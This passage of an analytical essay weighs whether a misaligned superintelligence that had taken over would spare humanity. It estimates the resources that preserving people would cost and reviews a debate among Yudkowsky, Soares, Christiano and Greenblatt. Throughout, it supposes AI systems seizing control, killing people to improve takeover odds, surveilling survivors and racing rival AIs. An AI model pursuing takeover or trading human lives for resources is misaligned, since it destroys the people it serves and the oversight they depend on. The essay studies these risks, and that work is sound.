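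Congress did not have to amend the Act for either change. Officials used a clause that had been there for decades and reinterpreted a word. The Act may have prevented about 291 extinctions, but protection has to continue indefinitely to work. If there were a 1% chance each year that people would abandon a species, the chance of their protecting it for a century would be only 37%.

### What greater wealth would change

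Someone who expects a superintelligence to preserve humans could reply that these cases are unusual. Most threatened species are in trouble because people want their land or water, and giving that up is costly. McCarthy and colleagues estimate that protecting important places for wildlife would cost roughly 20 times as much as looking after threatened species directly. A government that lets a mussel die out because saving it would mean growing less food might still save it if doing so cost nothing.

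This is a good reply to most of the cases on the Red List. An agent that could get everything it wanted without using the mussel's river would not face the farmers' choice. The reply also addresses part of the failure in Australia, since a richer government could have funded every application instead of choosing among them.

Other Australian failures came from ignorance and poor organisation, which greater intelligence might fix even if wealth did not. A superintelligence could probably work out what was eating the bats, and it would not need six months to approve a captive colony. If it alone controlled the world, no state department could veto its plans. But if several AIs shared power, they might still disagree about which of them was responsible for humans.

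A captive colony of melomys, which are small rodents, was already cheap for a country as rich as Australia. More wealth would have made it cheaper still, but it would not have made the officials who opposed captive breeding want one. Likewise, we need to know something about a superintelligence's values before we can say whether its wealth would help preserve humanity.

Wealth does not solve the problem in Clark's model either. A rich owner, like a poor one, kills the whales because the money will earn more elsewhere. The decision depends on how much the owner cares about the whales compared with the extra profit, and a larger fortune does not by itself change that comparison. In practice, protection has both weakened and succeeded as wealth has grown. The United States government has weakened the Endangered Species Act, although the country is far richer than when Congress passed it. Over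 the same period, sei whales recovered because governments agreed to ban hunting them.

Under the national security clause used for the Gulf exemption, the committee must grant an exemption once the defense secretary finds it necessary, even if the precautions cost almost nothing. Officials do not have to weigh the whales against the oil. A superintelligence might similarly put its own security ahead of a slight concern for humans, however little it would take to feed and house them.

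## What keeping humans alive would cost a superintelligence

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about whether a superintelligence would spare humans, but all three think it could do so with a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates this as a share of the Sun's light, while Christiano and Greenblatt guess at a share of everything an AI could ever obtain.

### Sunlight and food

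Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled as far as Earth, it covers an imaginary sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a small disc of it. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that reaches Earth is:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Yudkowsky puts Earth's radius at 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun at 150 billion metres. By these figures, Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. He treats this as the share of sunlight a superintelligence would give up by leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth.

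Keeping eight billion human bodies running would take about 800 gigawatts. That is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's total output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

People need more than the energy their bodies burn, however. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites a figure of about 180,000 terawatt-hours for human energy use in 2022. That averages 20 terawatts, or roughly 2,500 watts per person. It is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output, not counting the sunlight that crops need. Even a thousand times as much energy would be only a tenth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

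These are the most reliable figures in the debate because they follow from geometry and well-known measurements. They apply to an AI that already controls the Sun's output, and they don't include the work of looking after people.

An indifferent AI might also want the energy stored in living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, all life on Earth holds at most about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight, an amount the whole Sun emits in less than a millisecond. The energy would be useful to an AI that had not yet left Earth, but almost worthless to one that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

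### Why a month matters

Greenblatt and Christiano think that sparing humans would mainly slow a superintelligence down. An AI that had to keep Earth habitable would have to build factories, power plants and spacecraft there more slowly, so it would set out for other stars a little later. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

Delay reduces the resources a superintelligence could reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding ever faster, so a spacecraft that leaves too late can never reach some of them, even at nearly the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how quickly galaxies become unreachable.

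A light-speed signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, the region loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach.

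An AI that delayed by a month would thus lose about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Greenblatt's guess that an AI would give up well under a billionth by sparing humans is consistent with this rate, since losing a billionth would take a five-year delay. Losing 1% would take a delay of about 50 million years.

At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI's spacecraft could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but each year of delay would still put about the same share of that matter out of its reach. Ord (2020) concluded in *The Precipice* that the relative loss was too slow to justify a desperate rush into space.

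The rate depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The evidence for that model is strong, but Ord does not regard it as settled. If the acceleration stopped, the limits he describes might not apply.

The length of the delay is much less certain than how much an AI would lose for each year of delay. Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year", and that killing humans would give it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He stressed that the answer depended on how quickly AI and its industry developed. Neither he nor Greenblatt derived the estimate of a month from a construction plan.

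If development were extremely fast, the delay might be even shorter. Christiano suggested that on the views of Soares's institute, which he found implausible, the delay would be hours or days. A superintelligence delayed by a day would lose about one part in two trillion of its resources. People who expect AI to transform the world almost overnight therefore have reason to think that sparing humans would take an even smaller share.

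For an AI that spread across the reachable universe, a delay in setting out would matter far more than the loss of sunlight. By Ord's estimates, the stars in that region emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that, and the Sun's whole output is about 10⁻²⁰. Such an AI would want the Sun mainly because its energy could help the first spacecraft leave sooner. An AI that meant to stay in the Solar System would be giving up nearly all it had if it gave up the Sun.

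### Earth, shelters and uploads

The resources required also depend on what the AI preserves, and Greenblatt ranks three possibilities. Avoiding catastrophic damage to Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters on a ruined Earth would take less. Keeping them only as uploads, working digital copies of their brains, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less, though whether the uploaded people would have survived is a separate question.

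The order makes sense if delay is the main loss. To preserve Earth, the AI must limit its industry across the whole planet. If it moves people into shelters, it can let the air and oceans heat up, but it must first build the shelters and then supply them with food, air and cooling. Once it has scanned people's brains, it can use all of Earth's surface and run the copies whenever and wherever it likes. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, so Greenblatt's figure for uploads would require scanning that was very fast or hardly interfered with construction.

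| What the AI gives up | Share | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sun's output | Geometry |
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Sun's output | Measured power use |
| Humanity's energy use in 2022 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Sun's output | Energy statistics |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Reachable galaxies | Standard cosmology |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Reachable galaxies | Standard cosmology, but the month is a guess |
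| Whatever preserving Earth requires | Under 10⁻⁹ | Long-run resources | Greenblatt's guess |
| Whatever keeping uploads requires | About 10⁻¹² | Long-run resources | Greenblatt's guess |

The same losses look enormous in absolute terms. A month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. A commenter on the forum version of Greenblatt's notes made a similar point about matter, estimating that an AI could turn each kilogram into a computer performing at least 10³⁵ operations a second. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that weight in surroundings to live in minimal comfort, keeping that person alive for one second would mean forgoing about 10³⁹ operations, which would take all existing computers three billion years.

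The commenter concluded that a misaligned AI would not keep humans in their bodies. But on the same assumptions, all eight billion people and their surroundings would weigh 64 trillion kilograms, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. Whether the AI would care about the share or the absolute amount depends on its values.

### Heat

Preserving Earth's environment would be harder than its share of sunlight suggests. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Power from fusion, fission or fossil fuels adds heat from energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel, so it would warm the planet even if it released no carbon dioxide. Ground-based solar panels add less, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

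Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the energy that reaches Earth's surface against the energy that leaves it. If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, the average temperature rises by:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C). S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of that sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Human energy use now produces about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam attribute to human greenhouse gases, but an AI's industry could produce far more waste heat than humans do now.

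| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 °C |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80 °C |

In the last case, the average temperature would be about 95 °C, close to the boiling point of water. The formula is simple and probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed climate simulations of heat from industrial regions, and it gave a warming of 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44–0.54 °C.

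They find that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. An AI's industry might grow much faster. If its energy use started at today's level and doubled every year, it would reach about 1,000 times that level in ten years, or in ten months if it doubled every month.

To preserve Earth, the AI would have to stop expanding there in time and continue in space. This would constrain it, because the planet's oceans are a convenient coolant, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's supplement, and its rock could be turned into probes. But if the AI could already build in space, it would lose only the extra time that building there took. Christiano thinks this sort of damage from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more believable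 danger to humans than a Dyson swarm.

### A gap in the swarm

If the AI built a Dyson swarm, it would also have to keep a gap open for sunlight to reach Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth must orbit faster than Earth does to avoid falling inwards, so they would keep drifting across the line between Earth and the Sun. Keeping the gap aligned with Earth would take constant management, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is probably possible but would require effort. They add that the collectors would give off infrared radiation, which would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

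Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a swarm of solar panels. He found that life on Earth could survive only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit, where it would not block the sunlight. Even then, it would warm the planet enough to require temperature control.

He also considered a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. A structure at that distance needs about four and a half times as much surface as one at Earth's distance to catch the same amount of light. But the AI might want to build that far out anyway, because solar panels work better when cool, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains.

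Leaving Earth its sunlight would therefore mean giving up at least one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence would also have to steer its solar collectors, direct their heat or build them somewhere less convenient, and nobody has worked out how much that would add. It might instead capture energy in a way that avoids these problems, since solar panels are only the technology humans know.

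### An AI that cannot wait

The number of galaxies lost in a month's delay measures the AI's full loss only if it doesn't care when it gets what it wants. Many agents prefer to have things sooner, as the whale owner in Clark's model does. An AI that discounts the future at a rate of d a year would lose about d/12 of the total value by postponing everything it values by a month.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a month's delay would lose the AI 0.4% of what it valued, over 200 million times the loss from galaxies alone. Even at 0.0012% a year, far lower than the rates investors normally use, the loss would be a millionth. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of what it valued would then let humans die.

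Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a very small motivation to keep humans alive could fail. He notes that it also makes a takeover less likely. An AI that cares mostly about the near future has less to gain from conquering distant galaxies, especially if the conquest takes years, so it has more reason to accept a deal with humans. Nobody knows what discount rate a superintelligence would have, or whether its preferences would fit a simple discounting formula.

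### Several AIs in a race

Even a patient AI could lose a lot by delaying if it had a rival. Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry, and each doubles the size of its half every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect humans, the other will become twice as large, leaving the first with a third of the total instead of half. If they then divided the reachable universe in proportion to their size, the pause would have reduced the first AI's share by a third.

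The two AIs would lose almost nothing if both paused, but each might refuse for fear that the other would not pause. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a side fighting for its survival may take land or energy from humans to gain a few days. Greenblatt also worries about an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate.

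Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, competition between AIs adds little to the resources an AI would give up by protecting humans. AIs of similar strength might also agree on limits and check that everyone was keeping to them. In that case too, protecting humans would take few resources from each AI, though the AIs could just as easily reach an agreement that left humans out.

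### The danger of a second superintelligence

Surviving humans could also threaten the AI. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious opponent even if humans were not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to detect and stop every attempt while clever people tried to evade the monitoring.

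Christiano answered that this would also be negligible for a very powerful AI. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, proposed giving every person several superintelligent AI police. He thought that running them would not take much energy compared with what human bodies need. If each person's police used ten times as much power as that person's body, they would need 8 terawatts in all, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

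The energy for guards is therefore unlikely to be the problem, but a small chance of failure could be, because the AI has so much to lose. By Ord's reasoning, a one-in-five-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a year's delay. If sparing humans created a one-in-a-billion chance that a rival would take over, that would be as bad as five years' delay, which is a bigger loss than Greenblatt allows for everything involved in preserving humans. Christiano's figure is for serious inconvenience, which is much less bad than total defeat, and he thought the real chance would be far lower. These are guesses about a contest nobody has seen, and the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

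People in a sealed shelter would be easier to monitor than people with laboratories and chip factories, because they would have fewer chances to build a rival. The AI could also destroy the laboratories and factories but leave their owners alive. Uploads would be easier still to monitor, since the AI would control the computers they ran on.

The danger would be greatest early on, before the AI became too powerful for humans to threaten. Christiano thought a weak AI might find it hard to stop humans from being a threat without killing them. Such an AI also could not yet draw on the Sun or other galaxies for energy. If it controlled only as much energy as humanity uses now, human bodies would need about 4% of it.

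## When a slight concern is enough

An AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to provide the resources they need, however few. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with the example of Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but will not pay $77 towards a goal that is not his. Even if he gave out $77 at random, any particular goal would be unlikely to receive it, because he would run out of money before making three billion payments and there are far more than three billion things he could spend $77 on.

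Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is 0.06% of his fortune, or about a cent for each person on Earth. Yudkowsky had already said that he was not accusing Arnault of never doing good. He argued that Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and that this condition matters far more than the size of the fortune. The donations fit this argument, because they are nearly 600 times Christiano's millionth as a share of Arnault's wealth, but a cause he has not chosen still gets nothing from him.

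In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort or expense, but you almost certainly don't. They joke in a footnote that you might start now, just to spite them. The joke is fair, because keeping the stones is so easy that any motive, even spite, is enough.

These examples show that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it takes few resources, but they don't show what an agent with a slight concern would do. Whether an AI would have such a concern is a separate question, but we can work out how strong it would need to be for the AI to preserve humanity.

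### A simple threshold

Suppose an AI has two aims. One is human survival, which it either achieves or doesn't. The other is everything else it wants, which it achieves in proportion to the resources it uses. We score each aim from 0 to 1, and the second scores 1 if the AI devotes all the resources it could ever obtain to it. The AI gives human survival a weight of w and the other aim a weight of 1 − w. Preserving humans takes a share c of all the resources it could ever obtain.

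If the AI preserves humans, its total score is w + (1 − w)(1 − c). If it lets them die, its score is 1 − w. It therefore does better by preserving them when:

w / (1 − w) > c

For a tiny w, 1 − w is almost exactly 1, so the AI preserves humans if w is larger than c. Greenblatt guessed that c is less than 10⁻⁹ for preserving Earth, and that most of it comes from the delay to the AI's expansion.

| Weight on human survival (w) | Share required (c) | Gain from preserving humans | Loss to other ends | Result |
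|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Humans live |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | Humans die |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³ | Humans die |

The AI in the last row is so impatient that it would lose 0.4% of what it values from a month's delay. It lets humans die even though it cares about them as much as the AI in the first row does.

An AI with a weight of a millionth would give up a millionth of everything it could ever have to keep humans alive. By Ord's count, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so it would give up 20,000 of them. At a weight of 10⁻⁹, it would still give up 20 galaxies. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, an AI willing to give up at most one star for humanity has a w of only about 5 × 10⁻²². That is two billion times too small even for uploads, which Greenblatt guesses would take a trillionth of the AI's resources.

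### A small share of what?

The one-star AI shows why an agent with a slight concern for something need not set aside a slight share of its resources for it. A commenter on notes by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the inference from one to the other a fallacy. In the commenter's example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would buy only peaches, rather than buying an apple once in every hundred purchases. If they also wanted variety, they might still be content with their five favourite fruits and never buy apples.

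The same reasoning applies to charity. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) advised donors to support a single cause, especially when their gifts are small compared with the problem. *The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof. If the gifts are small, each extra dollar to a given charity does about as much good as the last, so the donor should give the whole donation to the charity where a dollar does the most good. This holds even when the donor is unsure which charity that is, because they can go with their best guess.

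The proof fails in two situations, and a superintelligence might be in both. The first is when a cause needs a fixed sum to reach a definite goal. Keeping humanity alive is such a cause, because once humans are safe, the AI need not devote more resources to them. The second is when a donor is so rich that their spending changes how much good the next dollar does. An AI that controlled whole galaxies might use up its best opportunities long before it ran out of resources.

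How much this helps humans depends on whether the AI's other goals have diminishing returns. Suppose that each star is worth as much to it as the last, and that it values human survival as highly as one star. If preserving humans takes a billionth of its resources, it will preserve them as long as it can reach fewer than a billion stars. If it then learns that it can reach 2 × 10²¹ stars, a billionth is two trillion stars, which it values more than human survival, so it lets humans die.

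Suppose instead that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it. The value of its resources R is then proportional to log R, and giving up a share c lowers log R by about c, however large R is. Such an AI would make the same choice with one star as with 20 billion galaxies. Economists often assume something similar about people, for whom an extra thousand dollars means less as they get richer.

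Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant being willing to devote between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources to something, even after learning that one was extremely rich. He called the taste for apples a "slight preference" instead. The commenter thought Greenblatt's idea of slight caring described people well, along with "parliaments of subagents", minds whose different motives bargain with one another. If a motive with a millionth of the votes controlled a millionth of the resources, it could preserve humanity a thousand times over. But the commenter thought the idea poorly described a typical system trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for succeeding at tasks.

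Another commenter found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to have anything like human scope insensitivity, arguing that this would cripple many of its general abilities. That seems too strong. A company can pursue profit ruthlessly and still give a fixed percentage to charity, and an AI could likewise calculate perfectly well while wanting some things only up to a point. However, Greenblatt's reply relies on a definition of slight caring that makes it almost bound to be enough for a patient AI in full control, so the difficult question becomes whether an AI would care in that way.

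In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend much more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He is surely right, but humanity gives up almost nothing by spending $100, whereas a trillionth of the reachable universe is about two billion stars. People's willingness to spend $100 on a whim is good evidence about an AI only if its concern would grow with its wealth.

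### Better uses for the same energy

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would spare the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need only if it cared about doing so more than about "every other thing it could achieve" with the energy. This restates the threshold, but the simple model compares human survival only with the AI's main ends. It leaves out the possibility that some other use of the energy would satisfy the AI's slight concern better than humans do.

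Suppose an AI that wants as many happy minds as possible sets aside 800 gigawatts for them, and can run a happy digital mind on one watt. It can then keep eight billion humans alive or run 800 billion digital minds. It will choose the digital minds, and humans will get nothing, even though there was enough power to save them all. A larger power budget would not help, because each extra watt would also support more happy minds if the AI used it to run digital ones.

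The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version in his book *Superintelligence*. An AI that wanted the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering might turn the accessible universe into whatever arrangement of matter produced pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom preferred a compromise that set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and used a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure. He argued that this would lose only a small fraction of the possible good.

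Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant, since the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. Setting the Milky Way aside might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares arguing from fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the compromise and might even find the fractional argument seductive. But his objection holds for an AI whose concern rises in proportion to the number of happy minds, because such an AI would consider the preserve a colossal waste, however small a part of the universe it was.

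The AI might also disagree with humans about which minds count. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that cares a little about people but decides that all life forms count nearly equally as people. It builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

Soares thinks this kind of substitution could happen even when an agent cares about the right creatures. He told Christiano that he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. The easiest way for an agent to give something less than a trillionth of its resources, he argued, is for there to be a close alternative that the agent likes better. An AI might likewise enjoy having humans around but prefer whatever it could build from their atoms.

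Christiano replied that most people trying to help a creature would notice if it hated the proposed help, and would try something else. This is a sensible description of how decent people behave, and Soares's fish example does not refute it, because fish cannot object. Humans could clearly tell an AI that they did not want it to replace them, but the objection would matter only to an AI that cared about their wishes and not just about having something like them around.

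### Concern for beings that already exist

People often refuse to replace something they value with something better, and Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends this bias towards keeping what has value. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. They can also value it for its special relation to them. Parents do not want to exchange their child for a cleverer one, even though they would be pleased if their child became cleverer.

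An AI with this bias towards existing people would not count a digital mind as a substitute for a human. Greenblatt expects that humans share this bias. Even fairly utilitarian people, he writes, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. By contrast, an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans just because they were already using some of it.

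Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the bias toward existing beings would survive much reflection. He told Christiano that he might himself come to see no reason to favour the beings alive in 2022 over others who could have lived instead. He expects ideas such as kindness to break down in unpredictable ways as a mind grows more powerful and changes its concepts, much as most people no longer arrange their lives around spirits thought to make plants grow. Christiano didn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to think. Neither can cite a mind that has reflected for that long, but Christiano's view fits better with how people now treat those they love.

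A bias can also vary in strength. Someone who would not replace a good painting with a slightly better one might still give it up to save a museum. Similarly, an AI with only a slight bias towards existing humans might keep them if the alternative were a somewhat happier set of minds, but replace them if the alternative were a trillion times as many minds.

### Competing small concerns

An AI that cared slightly about humans would presumably care slightly about other things too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined humans begging GPT-100, a distant successor of today's chatbots, to spare Earth. GPT-100 replies that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one, and then all the GPT-98s. Another commenter, replying to the comparison with Arnault, noted that humans would be asking only to keep something they already had, and thought this easier to grant than a random wish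 because it would not commit the giver to handing out money to everyone.

In the threshold model, these rivals are less of a problem than they seem. If a million groups each needed a billionth of the AI's resources, satisfying all of them would take only a thousandth. The AI would help both humans and the GPT-99s if each had a large enough weight. It would have to choose between groups only if more than a billion of them each needed that much.

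However, a very large number of wishes would weaken each one, because their weights cannot add up to more than 1. An AI with a trillion equally strong wishes would give each a weight of 10⁻¹², which is a thousand times too little if each needs a billionth of the AI's resources.

The commenter who compared peaches and apples pointed out that if slight motives can save humans, other slight motives might destroy them. An AI might have a mild wish to make Earth beautiful, restore its ecosystems or maximise obedience to its laws, and any of these could be easier without people. Greenblatt answered that the AI could keep humans alive elsewhere while it did something destructive to Earth. This is a good answer to the worry about survival, but those humans would still lose their planet because of a slight preference.

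### Wishes that nobody gets around to

People have many wishes they don't act on, even when doing so would take almost no effort. Most would probably prefer the ants outside their house to have enough to eat, other things being equal, but hardly anyone puts out sugar, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. Greenblatt writes that people and their organisations "basically never do a good job" of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do.

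He blames transaction costs, among other things. Before giving a dollar to save a snail, a donor has to learn that the snail exists, find someone who can help it and arrange the payment. The donor's time is worth far more than a dollar, so the gift really costs much more than a dollar. If this overhead takes a share *a* of an agent's resources, *w* must exceed roughly *c* + *a*, and for people *a* is often much larger than *c*.

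Greenblatt suggests that AIs carrying out a massive industrial expansion might be better placed to handle such things. They could presumably assign a few copies of themselves to the task, using a tiny part of their total capacity. Humans would also be hard to overlook, because they would be living where the AI would build first. An AI planning factories across the planet would have to decide what to do about the people there, while human builders don't have to decide anything about ants. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to keep humans alive, know that it wanted this, and never get around to it.

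A less orderly mind could fail in another way. The commenter with the peaches imagined an AI that sometimes chooses options it likes less, with the least-liked chosen least often. Such an AI might well preserve Earth if that took a single action, but a long plan would give it many chances to switch to something it liked more. With a 90% chance of continuing at each of 50 steps, it would finish the plan only about once in 200 attempts. An AI that sincerely chose to save humans when asked might still abandon them partway through. Very capable AIs should be better at completing plans, but they might also be better at noticing that they preferred something else.

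### Stronger aims on the other side

Because preserving humans would take so few resources, the AI's other wishes about humans could easily matter more than the resources. Christiano points out that even a tiny preference in either direction would outweigh the small gain from using people's land and energy. If the AI gave a weight of h to humans being gone, the weight it gave to preserving them, w, would have to exceed h + c, where c is the value of the resources needed. If w were one millionth and h were two millionths, humans would die, although most people would call both concerns negligible.

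An AI could have such a wish without hating humans. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Greenblatt notes that humans appear throughout an AI's training, so it might acquire some odd, specific aim about them that amounted to killing them. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the people alive at the time.

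During a takeover, the AI's desire for power could conflict with its concern for humans. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. Sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything else it hoped to gain, so it would do so only if w, the weight it gives to their survival, were more than about 0.01. A weight of a millionth, which would be enough once the AI was secure, would be ten thousand times too small. Greenblatt calls anything above a thousandth a large amount of motivation, but even that might not be enough here.

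Much less concern would be enough for an AI so powerful that killing people hardly improved its chances. If killing raised its chance of success by only one part in ten million, a weight of a millionth would be enough. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might even help an AI, for instance by letting it keep human allies. It would then have a selfish reason to spare people, but only until it could manage without those allies.

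## Whether an AI would care slightly about humans

If a patient AI had full control of the world, giving human survival a weight of only a billionth or so might be enough for it to preserve humanity. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI would care even that much. Nobody can examine a superintelligence, so both argue from how minds come to value anything, comparing the natural selection that shaped humans with the training that shapes AI systems.

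### Christiano's argument

Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to helping existing weak agents get what they want. He estimated that humans, the only highly intelligent species we can observe, devote more than a millionth. The view he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky therefore implies about a 90% chance that an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans. Christiano asked what could justify such confidence.

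Human preferences are messy and vary both between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences are as messy, each separate motive adds to the chance that at least one is kind. Suppose a mind has 1,000 equally strong motives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and that motive alone would have a thousandth of the total weight, a billion times more than a trillionth. This calculation holds only if the motives arise independently. If all 1,000 came from a single source, they would be all kind or all unkind, and the chance of kindness would still be one in a thousand.

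Selection also hardly acts against tiny amounts of kindness. A creature that gives away a millionth of its food is almost as likely to survive as one that gives away nothing, and an AI that devoted a millionth of its effort to kindness would score almost as well in training as one that devoted none. Whether a mind ends up slightly kind therefore depends mostly on the inductive biases of the process that formed it, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others when several would work equally well. Christiano thinks nobody understands these biases well enough to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness.

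He conceded that the peculiarities of human history might lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but said a figure near zero "seems like a joke". Soares replied that he had not tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, and that he might not go above 90%.

### Objections to reasoning from humans

Soares agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that people kept some horses after horses stopped being economically useful, because they enjoyed having them. But he considers getting an AI to care about people in that way a big part of the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Christiano replied that evolution made no effort to make humans kind, and they became somewhat kind anyway. He is right that we can't conclude an AI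 won't care about people just because we can't control whether it does.

One of Greenblatt's commenters reversed this objection, asking whether alignment should be fairly easy if a slight respect for people's wishes is likely to appear by default, since developers would only have to amplify it. Greenblatt does think such respect is reasonably likely to appear, even if developers make no serious effort beyond what helps them sell their product. But amplifying it would mean finding a motive with perhaps a billionth of the total weight and making it outweigh everything else, so it is consistent to believe both that slight concern is likely and that alignment is very hard.

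A subtler objection is that Christiano singles out kindness only because humans happen to have it, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Every intelligent species might conclude in this way that its own peculiar traits are common among minds. Christiano accepts that predicting AIs would love art would be such a mistake, since humans would ask about art only because they happen to love it. But he argues that any species building a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, whether or not the species itself is kind.

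That reply removes one source of bias but leaves another. Perhaps only species that cooperate in large groups develop computers, and perhaps evolving to cooperate tends to make a species kind. Kindness would then be common among species able to ask whether an AI would care about them, but the reason it is common might not apply to the AIs they build.

Other critics explain human kindness as a misfire, in which feelings that evolved for children and relatives spill over onto strangers and animals. Christiano answered that training could misfire too, since developers select AI systems for doing things people like and for appearing kind. If anything, he thought, humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AI systems do. Another explanation is that kindness is a flaw that arose because evolution had to fit the plan for a brain into a small genome. Christiano replied that AI systems have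 flaws of their own, and that he had seen no good argument that human flaws lead to kindness and AI flaws do not. He added that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them.

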